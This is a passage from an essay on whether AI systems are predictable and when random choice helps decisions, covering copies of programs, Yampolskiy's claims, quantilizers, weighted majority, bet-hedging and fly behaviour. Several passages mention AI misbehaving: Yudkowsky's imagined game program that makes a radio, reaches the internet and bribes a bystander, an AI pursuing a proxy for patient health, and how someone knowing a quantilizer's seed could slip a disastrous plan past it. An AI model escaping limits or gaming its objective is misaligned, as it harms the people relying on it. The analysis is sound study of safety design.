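The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so she can't rule out either treatment. In the worst case for B, the AI's model implies that all three unobserved kinds of patient would benefit from A and none from B, so B's lead would be 2/5 − 1/5 − 3/5, or −0.4. In the best case for B, the lead would be 2/5 − 1/5 + 3/5, or 0.8. Without any data, the lead could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data narrow the range, but it still includes both positive and negative values.

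Suppose instead that four patients in five had been at that blood pressure from the start, and that B had helped all of them while A had helped half. B would then lead by at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the observer could be certain that the AI would not choose A. Past behaviour is a better guide when the new circumstances were already common in the old setting. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that she can't rule out any option, no matter what she has seen. Observing the AI in several settings, or having some data about the new one, can help.

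Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. If the AI's probabilities in the familiar setting may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, B's lowest possible lead falls from −0.4 to −0.55. The AI may also have learned to pursue something that only resembles the patient's measured health. If the observer knows nothing about how closely the two are related, B's lowest possible lead returns to −1. She also needs to have seen the results of every treatment, which she would have if the AI had experimented for a while, but not if it had always prescribed its favourite.

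This result counts directly against the inference that a system must be predictable because it maximises. The observer can assume that the system always chooses the option with the highest score, but she still can't predict its choice because she doesn't know what the scores will be. But this limit applies only to an observer who has to rely on the system's behaviour.

### Running a copy

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that many programs are easy to predict. The halting problem does not prevent anyone from predicting what a ticket machine will do, and the three-position wheel will light its lamp every third second until someone stops it. A proof that no method works for all programs does not show how many programs in actual use are hard to predict.

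Their stronger reply is that an engineer can copy a deterministic program, give the copy the same input and see what it does before the original runs. She can learn a deterministic chess program's next move this way without being able to play chess, and with a copy of Turing's Manchester program she could have predicted any of its replies in two seconds.

Nobody can do this with a person, because there is no way to copy someone's brain, put the copy in tomorrow's meeting and see what it says. This is a real difference between people and programmed machines, and it supports the argument's conclusion better than anything about human irrationality does. But the difference is in what observers can do, so it would disappear if someone learned to copy brains, even if people remained exactly as they are.

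The method also has limits in practice. The copy must have the same internal state as the original, including the seed of any pseudorandom numbers, and repeated runs of a language model may differ even when the user types the same words. The engineer must also know the input in advance. A form with fifty yes-or-no questions has more than a thousand trillion possible sets of answers, so she can't test them all, and a system that talks to the public receives far more varied input than that. A copy of the two-light machine will show her how it responds to each forecast, but none of those forecasts will come true. Most people who use a company's AI also have no copy of it to run.

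### Yampolskiy's broader claim

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a system smarter than any human will do, even if they know its ultimate goals. He argues that if a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions this way.

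This argument extends the reasoning about Deep Blue from chess to everything. It is persuasive if a person tries to predict every decision using only her own intelligence. But if she runs a copy of the system, she can get the same decisions without being as smart as the system. She may also be able to predict many particular decisions without being able to predict them all. Yampolskiy says that Deep Blue's developers did not know what specific decisions it would make and could predict only that it would try to win. Their not knowing doesn't show that they couldn't have found out. He also cites Stephen Wolfram's principle that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them, but running a program ahead of time is a way of predicting what it will do.

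Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to other questions about what programs do. The theorem has the same limit, since it rules out a method that works for every program but leaves open what someone can prove about a particular program. His rule of thumb that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the system and the observer is also doubtful, because Turing thought nobody could predict his small program, which was not intelligent at all.

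Yampolskiy concedes that people can predict better than chance, and he quotes others who expect to do much better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that economic rationality would make some of the behaviour of competing superintelligent agents predictable, and the physicist Michael Nielsen proposes using the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes are predictable on a larger scale even though there is no shortcut for predicting their details.

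Even so, he concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This does not follow, because safety does not always require knowing what a system will do next. Suppose a neural network drives a toy train through a short program that passes on the orders "slow" and "stop" and replaces any other order with "stop". Perhaps nobody can predict the next order, but anyone who reads the short program can prove that it will never send an order to speed up. Bellot and colleagues similarly argue that weak predictability gives an important guarantee of safety if the options the observer can rule out are the unsafe ones.

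Unsafe options are much harder to list outside a toy railway, so complete safety may well be unattainable. Yudkowsky points out that every game and every computer is part of a very complicated world. A proof about which squares a noughts and crosses program can mark would not cover the case he imagines, in which the program turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

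## When choosing at random makes decisions worse and when it makes them better

A programmer can make a machine that nobody can predict by having it choose at random, without giving it chaotic rules or superhuman skill. HackerNoon's claim that a machine will never break a pattern for no reason is therefore wrong about any machine with a random number generator. But choosing at random usually makes decisions worse, because it sometimes means picking a worse option. The exceptions are all situations that break one of the assumptions behind this result.

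### Why mixing usually costs something

Suppose option A has an expected value of 10 and option B has 6. Someone who takes A with probability p, and B otherwise, can expect 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p. An even mixture gives 8, and only always taking A gives 10. With any number of options, choosing at random can't beat the best option, because the expected value of a mixture is a weighted average of the options' expected values, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. Choosing at random among options that tie for the highest expected value doesn't lower the expected value.

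Nominull, a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Lawful Uncertainty* (2008), made the same argument about algorithms. Randomness spreads an algorithm's behaviour over a range, and at least one behaviour in that range must do at least as well as the average. Nominull allowed an exception when the world responds to the algorithm itself as well as to its behaviour, as an opponent in rock-paper-scissors might.

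The proof also assumes that the scores are correct, that finding the best option takes no time or effort, and that a random plan only mixes the results of the available fixed plans.

A guessing task with cards meets all these conditions. Each card is blue with probability 0.7 and red otherwise, whatever came before. Someone who always guesses blue will be right 70% of the time. Someone who guesses blue on a random 70% of trials will be right when guess and card are both blue (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both red (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which adds up to only 58%. Psychologists call guessing in these proportions probability matching. Someone who guesses blue 70% of the time because of an elaborate theory about when red is due will also be right 58% of the time if the theory has no connection with the actual order of the cards.

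*The role of working memory in information acquisition and decision making* (Rakow, Newell and Zougkou, 2010) describes a version of this task that Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards ran in 1966. One of two lights came on in each of 1,000 trials. The more common light had a probability of 0.7 for some participants and 0.6 for others. On each trial, participants could either watch the lights or bet on one of them. A bet won or lost 5 cents, but participants didn't find out which light had come on when they bet. The best plan was to watch for a while at the start and then always bet on the light that had come on more often. Participants watched about ten times as often as this plan required, spread their watching over the whole session, and divided their bets between the two lights.

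According to a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, participants bet on the more common light 76% of the time. If its probability was 0.7, they would have been right 60.4% of the time and earned about 1 cent per bet on average, half of what they would have earned by always betting on that light. They couldn't learn anything by betting on the rarer light, because they got no feedback on their bets.

Not everyone makes this mistake. In two experiments, Rakow and colleagues found that people with larger memory spans or higher intelligence were more likely to stick to the more common light. But they also cite a study in which nursery children did so more than any older group, and others suggesting that able people go wrong by looking for patterns that aren't there. Psychologists disagree about how much money helps. According to Vecon Lab's *Probability Matching Experiment*, some researchers have found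 that matching is rare when correct guesses earn money. Rakow and colleagues report that people playing for real stakes usually choose the more common option somewhat more often than it occurs, but not every time.

These bets support the argument's fourth step because they were irrational given the goal of earning money. They may also have been hard to predict individually, but this did not help the participants, since nobody was using predictions of their bets against them.

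If the cards are independent, always guessing blue is better than guessing randomly, even for someone who cares only about getting an exceptionally high score, such as 95%. One of Yudkowsky's readers had objected that random guessing would be better for such a guesser. But if the prize is for getting ten out of ten, guessing blue every time wins with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, while any sequence with one red guess wins about 1.2% of the time. The reader would be partly right about a shuffled pack of exactly seven blue cards and three red ones, because guessing blue every time can't win there. The guesser has to name three cards as red, but she gains nothing by choosing them at random, since any three give her one chance in 120.

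### An opponent who predicts the choice

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Anna wins £1 from Ben if the coins match, and he wins £1 from her if they differ. Suppose Ben knows Anna's plan, but not how any coin she tosses will land. If she always shows the same side, he shows the other and she loses £1 every round. If she tosses a fair coin to decide, she has an even chance of matching him whatever he shows, so she breaks even on average.

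More generally, if Anna shows heads with probability p, her expected winnings are 2p − 1 pounds when Ben shows heads and 1 − 2p pounds when he shows tails. Unless p is one half, one of these is negative, and Ben will choose the side that produces it. In the mixing proof, each option had a value of its own, but here the value of showing heads depends on what Ben expects Anna to do.

This undermines the argument's inference that a program must be predictable because it always takes its highest-scoring option. Suppose a program plays for Anna and scores each plan against an opponent who knows it. Always showing heads or always showing tails scores −£1, while tossing a coin scores £0. The program therefore picks the coin, so Ben can't predict its next move better than chance. Some poker programs choose at random for the same reason.

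The right probabilities depend on the stakes. Suppose that Anna wins £3 when both coins show heads, with everything else as before. If she shows heads with probability p, she can expect to win 4p − 1 pounds a round when Ben shows heads and 1 − 2p pounds when he shows tails. These are equal when p is one third, and she then gains about £0.33 a round on average whatever he does. She should show heads less often than tails, even though heads can win her more, because Ben has more reason to avoid showing heads.

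Flipping a coin protects Anna from being predicted, but it doesn't let her exploit Ben's mistakes. In the original game, if he shows heads 60% of the time, she would gain an average of 20p a round by always showing heads, but nothing by flipping a coin. She does better with the coin only if he is good enough at predicting her. Steinhardt points out in *The Power of Noise* that an opponent doesn't have to be superintelligent to do this. Anyone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing, on average, by choosing at random.

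The coin also works only if Ben can't see how it has landed. Tossing a coin to choose the forecast is useless against the machine that lights whichever colour was not forecast, because it receives the forecast before it lights anything.

### A chooser who cannot tell where she is

Suppose an engineer runs two identical copies of a program and pays a prize if one answers 0 and the other answers 1. If the program is deterministic and both copies have the same state and input, they give the same answer and lose. If each copy independently picks 0 or 1 with equal odds, they win half the time. Randomness helps here because it lets identical copies give different answers, even though nobody is trying to predict them.

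The absent-minded driver has the same difficulty. She is driving home past two junctions that look identical, and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. Turning off at the first junction is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If her rule is to turn off, she gets 0 because she turns at the first junction, and if her rule is to continue, she gets 1. No fixed rule gets her the 4, because she would have to act differently at two junctions she can't tell apart.

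Suppose instead that she continues with probability p at each junction. She reaches the second junction and turns off there with probability p(1 − p), and drives past both with probability p². Her expected value is:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, which gives 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. The best fixed rule gives only 1.

Tossing a coin once before the journey, to decide between always turning off and always continuing, would not help, because it only mixes the fixed plans and so can't be worth more than 1. Making a new random choice at each junction lets her act differently at the two, which no fixed plan allows. The proof fails here because it depends on a random plan only mixing the results of the fixed ones.

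The mixing result still applies to each choice taken separately. If the driver follows her plan, she always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three, so three fifths of her arrivals are at the first. Turning off is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 on average. Continuing is worth 1 at the second junction and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 at the first, because she will choose at random again at the second. Its average is therefore also 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two actions are worth the same, choosing between them at random does not lower her average payoff.

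She would do better still if she could record that she had passed the first junction, for example by tying a ribbon to the steering wheel. She could then turn off at the second every time and get 4. Choosing at random only partly makes up for not knowing which junction she is at. A commenter on MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Worse Than Random* compares her situation to facing an opponent, because someone with an imperfect memory has to treat her past and future selves as other people.

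### A score that may be wrong

A maximiser will choose a disastrous plan if a fault in its scoring gives that plan the highest score. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed a design called a quantilizer, which limits this danger by choosing partly at random.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some ordinary way of behaving, such as a typical human worker's. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top plans whose base probabilities add up to q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to those probabilities. If q is 0.1 and the base distribution describes a human worker, the quantilizer acts as the worker would in the highest-scoring tenth of cases.

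A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. Let b(a) be the base probability of plan a, and h(a) the harm it would do, which is never below zero. The expected harm of ordinary behaviour, H, is the sum of b(a) × h(a) over all plans. The quantilizer discards most plans and divides the probabilities of the rest by q so that they add up to 1. Each plan's probability is therefore at most b(a)/q, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most the sum of b(a)/q × h(a), which is H/q.

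Suppose a worker chooses among 1,000 plans at random, with each equally likely. One plan would do £1 million of harm and the others none, so the expected harm is £1,000. Suppose also that a fault gives the disastrous plan the top score.

| Chooser | Chance of the disastrous plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worker | 1 in 1,000 | £1,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 100 | £10,000 |
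| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10 | £100,000 |
| Maximiser | Certain | £1,000,000 |

A fixed rule, such as always taking the plan with the fiftieth-highest score, could also avoid this particular disaster, but another fault might put the disastrous plan fiftieth. The quantilizer's bound holds whichever plans are harmful, as long as that doesn't depend on the random draw. The mixing result still holds here, since at least one of the top 100 plans must have a true value at least as high as their average. But nobody knows which one, and the scores aren't a reliable way to find it.

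The drawback of this protection is that the quantilizer passes over some good plans when the scores are right. The protection also depends on the base distribution being fairly safe, because ten times a large harm may be intolerable. The bound weakens if the system quantilizes each step of a long plan separately. With q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of three steps could become up to 1,000 times as likely as under ordinary behaviour.

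### The weighted majority algorithm

The weighted majority algorithm combines the predictions of several forecasters, called experts. *Randomised Algorithms* (Sauerwald, 2022) introduces it with the example of a share price that goes up or down each day. All n experts start with a weight of 1. Each day the algorithm adds up the weights of the experts who predict "up" and of those who predict "down", and chooses the prediction with the larger total. Each expert who was wrong then loses a set fraction of their weight, which is one half in the calculations below.

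The algorithm can't do very much worse than the best expert. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, and that part halves, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After M mistakes, the total is at most n × (3/4)^M. If the best expert has made m mistakes, that expert's weight alone is (1/2)^m, and the total can't be less than this. Putting the two together gives:

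M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

A random version follows "up" or "down" with a probability equal to that side's share of the weight. If a fraction F of the weight is on the wrong side on some day, the algorithm makes a mistake with probability F, and the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − F/2. Since this factor is never more than e^(−F/2), the same comparison with the best expert shows that:

Expected mistakes ≤ 1.39 × (m + log₂ n)

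If the best of 16 experts makes ten mistakes, the deterministic version makes at most 33 and the random one makes at most about 19 on average. Penalising wrong experts less can bring the multiplier of m, the best expert's number of mistakes, close to 2 for the deterministic version and close to 1 for the random one.

No deterministic method can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best expert. shelat (2016) gives a simple case with two experts, one who always recommends buying and one who always recommends selling. The share price does the opposite of whatever the algorithm predicts. After t days the algorithm has made t mistakes, but the better expert has made at most t/2, because only one of the two is wrong each day. A forecaster who tosses a coin every day will be wrong only half the time on average, as long as the price moves can't depend on how the coin lands.

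In a four-day example from Sauerwald, each of two experts is wrong twice, and the deterministic version is wrong every day:

| Day | Experts' weights | Experts' forecasts | Price | Random version's chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | Up, down | Down | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 and 1 | Up, down | Up | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Down, up | Up | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 and 1/2 | Up, down | Up | 2/3 |

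The random version makes 7/3 mistakes on average. Flipping a coin would average only two, because in this example, whenever one expert has the better record, that expert's next prediction is wrong.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky doubts that the random version is really better. In MinibearRex's summary, he holds that adding randomness can improve a system only if the system was doing worse than random. Anyone who recognises this should be able to design a better system without randomness. For example, if a program chooses between two answers and is wrong 80% of the time, a coin flip would do better by being right half the time, but reversing the program's answers would make it right 80% of the time.

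He objects that the random version of weighted majority repeats the mistake of the people who guessed cards. Suppose three quarters of the weight is on "up", and this fairly estimates the probability. Following the majority is then right 75% of the time, while the random version is right only 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of the time. The random version still has a lower upper bound on mistakes, because the proofs allow for prices that respond to a deterministic prediction but not to a random draw. If the opponent received a copy of the random numbers in advance, the random version would make exactly the same predictions, but its bound would no longer hold. He also points out that a lower bound of this kind doesn't show that an algorithm will make fewer mistakes. He expects the deterministic version to do better on most real problems, where there is no opponent.

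He is right about what the bounds prove. The weights change in the same way whichever version makes the predictions, so we can compare the two on the same data. The deterministic version makes a mistake only when at least half the weight is on the wrong prediction, and then the random version has at least an even chance of making one too. The deterministic version's total is therefore at most twice the random version's average, and it may be far lower. If 30% of the weight is on the wrong prediction every day, the deterministic version follows the majority and never makes a mistake, while the random version is wrong on 30% of days on average.

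The general claim is less secure. In matching pennies, a player whose opponent predicts her choices loses every round, which is worse than she would do by choosing at random. She can't fix this by reversing her choices, because the opponent will predict the reversal too. Yudkowsky makes an exception for this case, saying that randomness helps by making the opponent's intelligence less effective.

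The absent-minded driver is a harder case for Yudkowsky, since she has no opponent. If turning off at the second junction is worth 2.5 instead of 4, always continuing still gives 1. Tossing a fair coin at each junction gives 2.5/4 + 1/4 = 0.875, so the fixed rule beats the coin. But continuing with probability 5/6 does better than both, giving about 1.04. So adding randomness can improve a system that was already beating a fair coin. Yudkowsky could reply that "worse than random" means worse than some random plan, but then the claim is true by definition and gives no reason to be suspicious of randomness.

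### Aaronson and Steinhardt's replies

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts the mixing result. Steinhardt quotes him as saying that randomness "provably never helps in average-case complexity", where the probabilities of the possible inputs are fixed. But Aaronson says it can help in the worst case, where an algorithm has to work well on every input.

His example is a string of digits, a quarter of which are ones and the rest zeros. The ones are all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which. If the string has a million digits, an algorithm that checks positions in a fixed order may need 250,001 checks to be certain, because the first 250,000 may all be zeros. An algorithm that checks positions at random has a one-in-four chance of finding a one each time, so it needs about four checks on average, and this is true of every such string.

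Aaronson assumes the worst possible string for both algorithms and averages only over the random choices that one of them makes, although some readers thought he was unfairly comparing one algorithm's worst case with the other's average. If the digits within the correct half were in random order, an algorithm that alternated between the two halves in a fixed order would also need only about four checks. It makes no difference whether the string or the order of checking is random, as long as the two are unrelated.

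Yudkowsky would replace the phrase "worst case" with the assumption that the environment is a hostile superintelligence that can read everything about the algorithm except its random numbers. Aaronson replied that computer scientists assume the worst because they don't know which inputs an algorithm will receive, not because they believe in such an enemy. Yudkowsky has shown that someone who knows the probabilities of the inputs never needs randomness to do well on average. Aaronson has shown that randomness is sometimes necessary for a guarantee that covers every input. Both are right, so the remaining dispute is whether people usually know enough about the inputs to do without randomness.

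Steinhardt argues that they often don't. One of his examples is quicksort, which sorts a list by picking an item, separating the others into those that come before it and those that come after it, and then sorting each group in the same way. If it always picks the first item and the list of 1,000 different items is already in order, it makes 499,500 comparisons, because each step removes only one item. If it picks at random, it averages about 11,000 comparisons on any such list. The slow case can arise without an adversary, since people often sort lists that are already in order. A programmer could handle ordered lists by always picking the middle item, the sort of improvement Yudkowsky has in mind. But some other arrangement will be slow for that rule, and she may not know whether it will turn up.

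Steinhardt adds that programmers want to reuse components in many places. If a sorting program works well only when its inputs have certain probabilities, nobody can check whether they do by looking at a single list, and every program that supplies the lists has to meet this requirement. This is a strong practical argument for guarantees that hold for any input, and randomness is often the most efficient way to get them.

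He also gives the example of a job training trial. If the organisers choose who gets the training, they may pick people who would have earned more anyway. Assigning people at random makes it unlikely that such differences explain the result, including differences the organisers never thought of. Someone who knew all the relevant differences might be able to choose better-balanced groups, but people often run trials because they know little about what they are studying.

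His example of a trade involves two people, whereas the proof concerns a single chooser. A seller values an item at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. They can agree that the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of getting the item. The seller gives up $400 in expected value and the buyer gains $500, so each is $50 better off on average. The mixing result still holds for each of them, since the seller would prefer to take the money and keep the item, and the buyer would prefer to be certain of getting it. But neither would agree to the other's favourite outcome. The lottery helps because two people with different interests have to accept the same plan.

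Such lotteries may be less useful in practice than they look. A commenter on the essay had proposed in an economics dissertation that people in a lawsuit could use them to settle, but had never seen anyone do so. When the commenter asked the judge Richard Posner whether he would use lotteries himself, Posner said it would get him impeached.

Steinhardt also appeals to P versus BPP, an unsolved question in computer science. The question is whether every problem that a randomized algorithm can solve quickly, with a tiny chance of error on each input, also has a fast deterministic algorithm that is always right. He argues that if randomness were never useful, the answer would obviously be yes, but nobody had proved it when he wrote. This is the weakest part of his case, because he concedes that most experts expect the answer to be yes, and the lack of a proof doesn't show that randomness is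 needed.

### Exploring and searching

An option with a lower expected value may still be worth trying for the information it gives. Suppose one slot machine pays £5 every time, and another pays either £9 every time or nothing, with equal probability. The second machine's expected payment on the first play is only £4.50. But someone with 100 plays who tries it once and then sticks with the better machine averages £697.50 in total, compared with £500 from playing only the first machine. This is consistent with the mixing result, which concerns the total value of a plan and not just its first payment. The player doesn't need randomness here and should just try the uncertain machine first. Choosing at random is a convenient way to explore when there are too many options to plan for.

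Turing thought it probably wise to give a learning machine a random element, because he saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He illustrated random search with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81, which equals (8 + 1)². Counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st try. Drawing at random from the 149 numbers between 50 and 200 takes 75 tries on average without repeats, or 149 if the searcher doesn't keep track of what she has tried.

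Counting down from 199 would have taken 119 tries. Someone who tossed a coin to decide which end to start from would average (31 + 119)/2 tries, which is also 75. This is worse than counting up, as follows from the mixing result, but a searcher can't know in advance which direction is better.

Turing said the advantage of random search in this puzzle is that the searcher doesn't have to remember what she has tried, and that repeats matter little if there are several solutions. He did not claim it was faster. A systematic search may also have to get through an enormous block of numbers with no solution in it. Aaronson's string of digits has both many solutions and long stretches that contain none. Turing expected learning to be like this, and noted that evolution also searches at random.

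### Whether the chance has to be real

None of these benefits requires numbers that are unpredictable in principle. Ben can't exploit Anna's choices if he can't work them out, whether they come from physical noise or a pseudorandom generator. Yudkowsky says that a strong cryptographic generator is good enough in practice against an opponent. But if Ben learns the seed and the rule, he can calculate every choice in advance and win every round. He could also win every round against truly random choices if he saw each one before he played, so keeping the choices secret matters more than making them truly random.

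Keeping the seed secret isn't enough if the generator is weak. The small rule described earlier, for example, gave 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on. If Anna shows heads for even numbers and tails for odd ones, she will always alternate between heads and tails. Ben would notice within a few rounds, even without knowing the rule.

The driver has no opponent, so she doesn't need a secret seed, but her generator must not restart from the same seed at each junction. If it does, it produces the same number both times, and she is again following a fixed rule. Its internal state has to change between junctions, so it keeps a record of the journey that she can't. The two copies of a program likewise need different seeds, or they will give the same answer.

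For sorting and searching, the random numbers only have to be unrelated to any pattern in the data. Numbers from an ordinary generator usually are, although Aaronson mentions that people have had strange problems using pseudorandom numbers in simulations. The quantilizer's numbers must also be unrelated to where harmful plans fall in its ranking. If the people who supply the plans know the generator's seed and how the quantilizer will rank the plans, they can put a disastrous one where the draw will fall.

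## How natural selection shapes human choices, including erratic ones

The usual reply to the argument compares natural selection with programming and training. When an inherited trait helps animals reproduce, it becomes more common in later generations. Over many generations, this process shaped the drives and mental shortcuts behind people's choices, including some that look irrational. On this view, if a machine only carries out its program, a person in the same sense only acts on the drives and shortcuts that selection produced.

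An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. People act on their adaptations whether or not these still have that effect, so natural selection can shape their choices without making them maximisers of reproduction. Hardly anyone choosing lunch, for example, considers how it will affect their number of descendants.

Contraception is the clearest example. The desire for sex spread because sex led to children. A couple who use contraception satisfy that desire without having children, which is what they want even though it lowers their reproductive success. The taste for sugar presumably spread because sweet fruit supplied energy when food was often scarce. Someone who puts calorie-free sweetener in her coffee gets the sweetness without the energy, and is happy with that. A man who ruins his health by eating too many sweets may both lower his reproductive success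 and act against his own wishes, if he also wants to stay healthy.

### Why people want things other than descendants

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain why people want things other than descendants, even though only descendants count in evolution. They show that someone who understood the world perfectly would leave more descendants by caring about nothing else than by also liking food and sex for their own sake. They argue that people have these other desires because nobody understands the world that well. Mutations can easily strengthen a sexual urge or a liking for carrots, and selection keeps the versions that work. It is vastly harder for mutations to build in the knowledge that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth, or an understanding of what vitamin A does. People also can't learn the connection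 between nutrients and healthy births quickly enough to use it.

In their model, an individual decides whether to accept an option, such as eating some food. Her chance of success, meaning that she survives long enough to reproduce, is p if she accepts and q if she refuses. By selection's measure she should accept whenever p is greater than q. But she sees only unreliable signs of p and q, and she has to interpret all signs by the same fixed rule, even if some kinds are more reliable than others. Let δ be her estimate of p − q. If she cares only about success, she accepts when δ > 0. If she also enjoys eating, by an amount y on a scale where success is worth 1, she accepts when:

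y + δ > 0

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that, special coincidences aside, the best value of y is zero only if she interprets the signs flawlessly.

Suppose food has been plentiful for years, and a forager estimates that climbing a tree for fruit would lower her chance of success from 0.60 to 0.57, a change (δ) of −0.03. But a famine is coming, and the fruit would raise her chance to 0.65. If she cared only about success, she would leave the fruit. If she also enjoys fruit, and that enjoyment is worth 0.05 to her, the total is 0.02 and she climbs. If she sees a leopard under the tree and δ falls to −0.30, she stays away. Her taste for fruit corrects a common error without overriding strong evidence.

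A desire for something is useful only when people don't understand that it leads to something else they want. For example, selection need not make people enjoy courtship for itself if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it.

Samuelson and Swinkels use the same idea to explain temptation. Cashews are hard to resist in a bowl on the table but easy to leave in the pantry, which looks inconsistent. They suppose that our ancestors could judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but could learn little from several years of plenty about whether famine would come next year. Their decisions not to hunt were therefore more trustworthy than their decisions not to eat the meat in front of them. Selection would favour people who feel worse when they leave available food uneaten, because this feeling makes them eat what is within reach without driving them to hunt when it is dangerous. It also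 creates internal conflict, so some people stay out of a restaurant even though they know they would resist the steak.

A host who knows where the nuts are can predict quite well that a guest will ignore the ones in the cupboard and finish the ones on the table, even though the guest may seem to have no settled preferences. In the model, selection favours such desires if past conditions were of the right kind, but whether they were is a historical question outside the model's scope.

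### A lineage that spreads its risks

Selection can also favour random choice. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) models individuals that live for one season, choose one of two actions, reproduce without mating and die. Each inherits its parent's probability of choosing each action.

Suppose animals can breed either in a valley or on a hillside. The valley floods in 30% of seasons, and the hillside dries out in the other 70%. Animals at the failed site have no offspring, and those at the other site have three each. An animal therefore averages 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 offspring in the valley and 0.9 on the hillside. The odds are the same as in the card-guessing task, where the best plan was to guess the more common colour every time. But if every member of a lineage breeds in the valley, the first flood wipes out the lineage.

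Let f be the proportion that breeds in the valley. A dry season multiplies the lineage by 3f and a wet one by 3(1 − f). Since 70% of seasons are dry in the long run, the average growth per generation is:

G = 3 × f^0.7 × (1 − f)^0.3

The best f maximises ln G = ln 3 + 0.7 ln f + 0.3 ln(1 − f). The slope of this function, 0.7/f − 0.3/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.7, where the lineage grows by a factor of about 1.63 per generation.

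| Proportion in the valley | Expected offspring per animal in one season | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.10 | 0 (extinction) |
| 90% | 1.98 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0 (extinction) |

The two measures differ because growth multiplies from season to season. Over ten seasons, a lineage that always uses the valley has a 2.8% chance of growing 59,049-fold and otherwise dies out. Its average growth is 1,668-fold, compared with 131-fold for a 70/30 lineage in a typical run of seven dry seasons and three wet ones. But the higher average comes entirely from the few cases in which the valley lineage survives, and given enough seasons it will die out.

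Biologists call this bet-hedging, because varied behaviour within a lineage keeps one bad season from destroying it. Brennan and Lo build on work by Cooper and Kaplan, who in 1982 described such strategies as "adaptive coin-flipping". An animal that picks the hillside lowers its own expected number of offspring, which is irrational if that number is its goal, yet lineages in which some animals do this outgrow all others. Cooper and Kaplan saw this as a form of altruism. Grafen, in 1999, preferred to change the measure of fitness so that no animal counts as making a sacrifice. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, go further and define intelligence as behaviour that increases the probability of reproductive success. By that definition the couple who use contraception are acting unintelligently, which seems a good reason to distinguish selection's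 measure of success from the chooser's.

The result depends on everyone facing the same weather. If each animal has its own valley and hillside, which fail independently of other animals' sites, a large lineage that always uses valleys multiplies by about 2.1 each season, while a 70/30 lineage multiplies by only 1.74, so selection favours the choice that is best for the individual. The result also depends on the failures being severe. If animals at the failed site still have one offspring each, the best split is 90/10, and if they have two, every animal should choose the valley.

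The lineage doesn't need real chance either. A rule that sent seven in ten animals to the valley based on hatching order would work just as well, even if an observer could predict where each animal would go.

Because growth multiplies, selection can also favour caution. Two seasons that average three offspring multiply a lineage by nine if each brings three, but only by eight if one brings two and the other four. The better season would have to bring 4.5 offspring to make up for the worse one.

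### Erratic escape

A fleeing animal has a different reason to behave erratically. Like the player in matching pennies, it loses if its opponent can guess its next move, so it benefits from unpredictability itself. Biologists call this kind of evasion protean. *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (Maye, Hsieh and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of male house flies, which follow a female's turns with a delay of only about 30 milliseconds. If the males could predict her next turn, they could take a short cut and catch her with much less effort.

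Some experimental evidence suggests that predators affect how variably their prey behave. In *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival*, researchers reared fruit flies with or without spiders and recorded their left and right turns in a Y-shaped maze. Both groups turned right about half the time overall, but individual preferences varied more among the 153 males reared with spiders than among the 143 reared without them (0.11 against 0.08 on the researchers' measure of spread). This is closer to bet-hedging than to erratic escape, because the flies differed more from one another. A spider that has watched a fly before can predict its turns more easily if the fly strongly prefers the right than if it turns either way equally often.

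Maye and colleagues looked for unpredictability within single flies. They glued each fly to a small hook inside a white drum and measured how hard it tried to turn during a 30-minute flight. There were three groups of 13 flies. In one group, the drum was blank and nothing the flies did changed what they saw. In the other two, the drum carried a stripe or an even pattern and rotated when the fly tried to turn.

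The flies in the blank drum kept making sudden turns. If flies only respond to what they sense, these turns should have come from noise in the nervous system. The simplest kind of noise would space the turns like the clicks of a Geiger counter, but the flies left too many long gaps. A random process whose rate also varies at random can produce such gaps, but their order shouldn't matter. When the researchers shuffled each fly's gaps, they found that the order did matter, so what a fly had done earlier affected when it turned next. They could also forecast the later part of a recording from the earlier part more accurately when they allowed for nonlinear rules, in which effects are not proportional to their causes.

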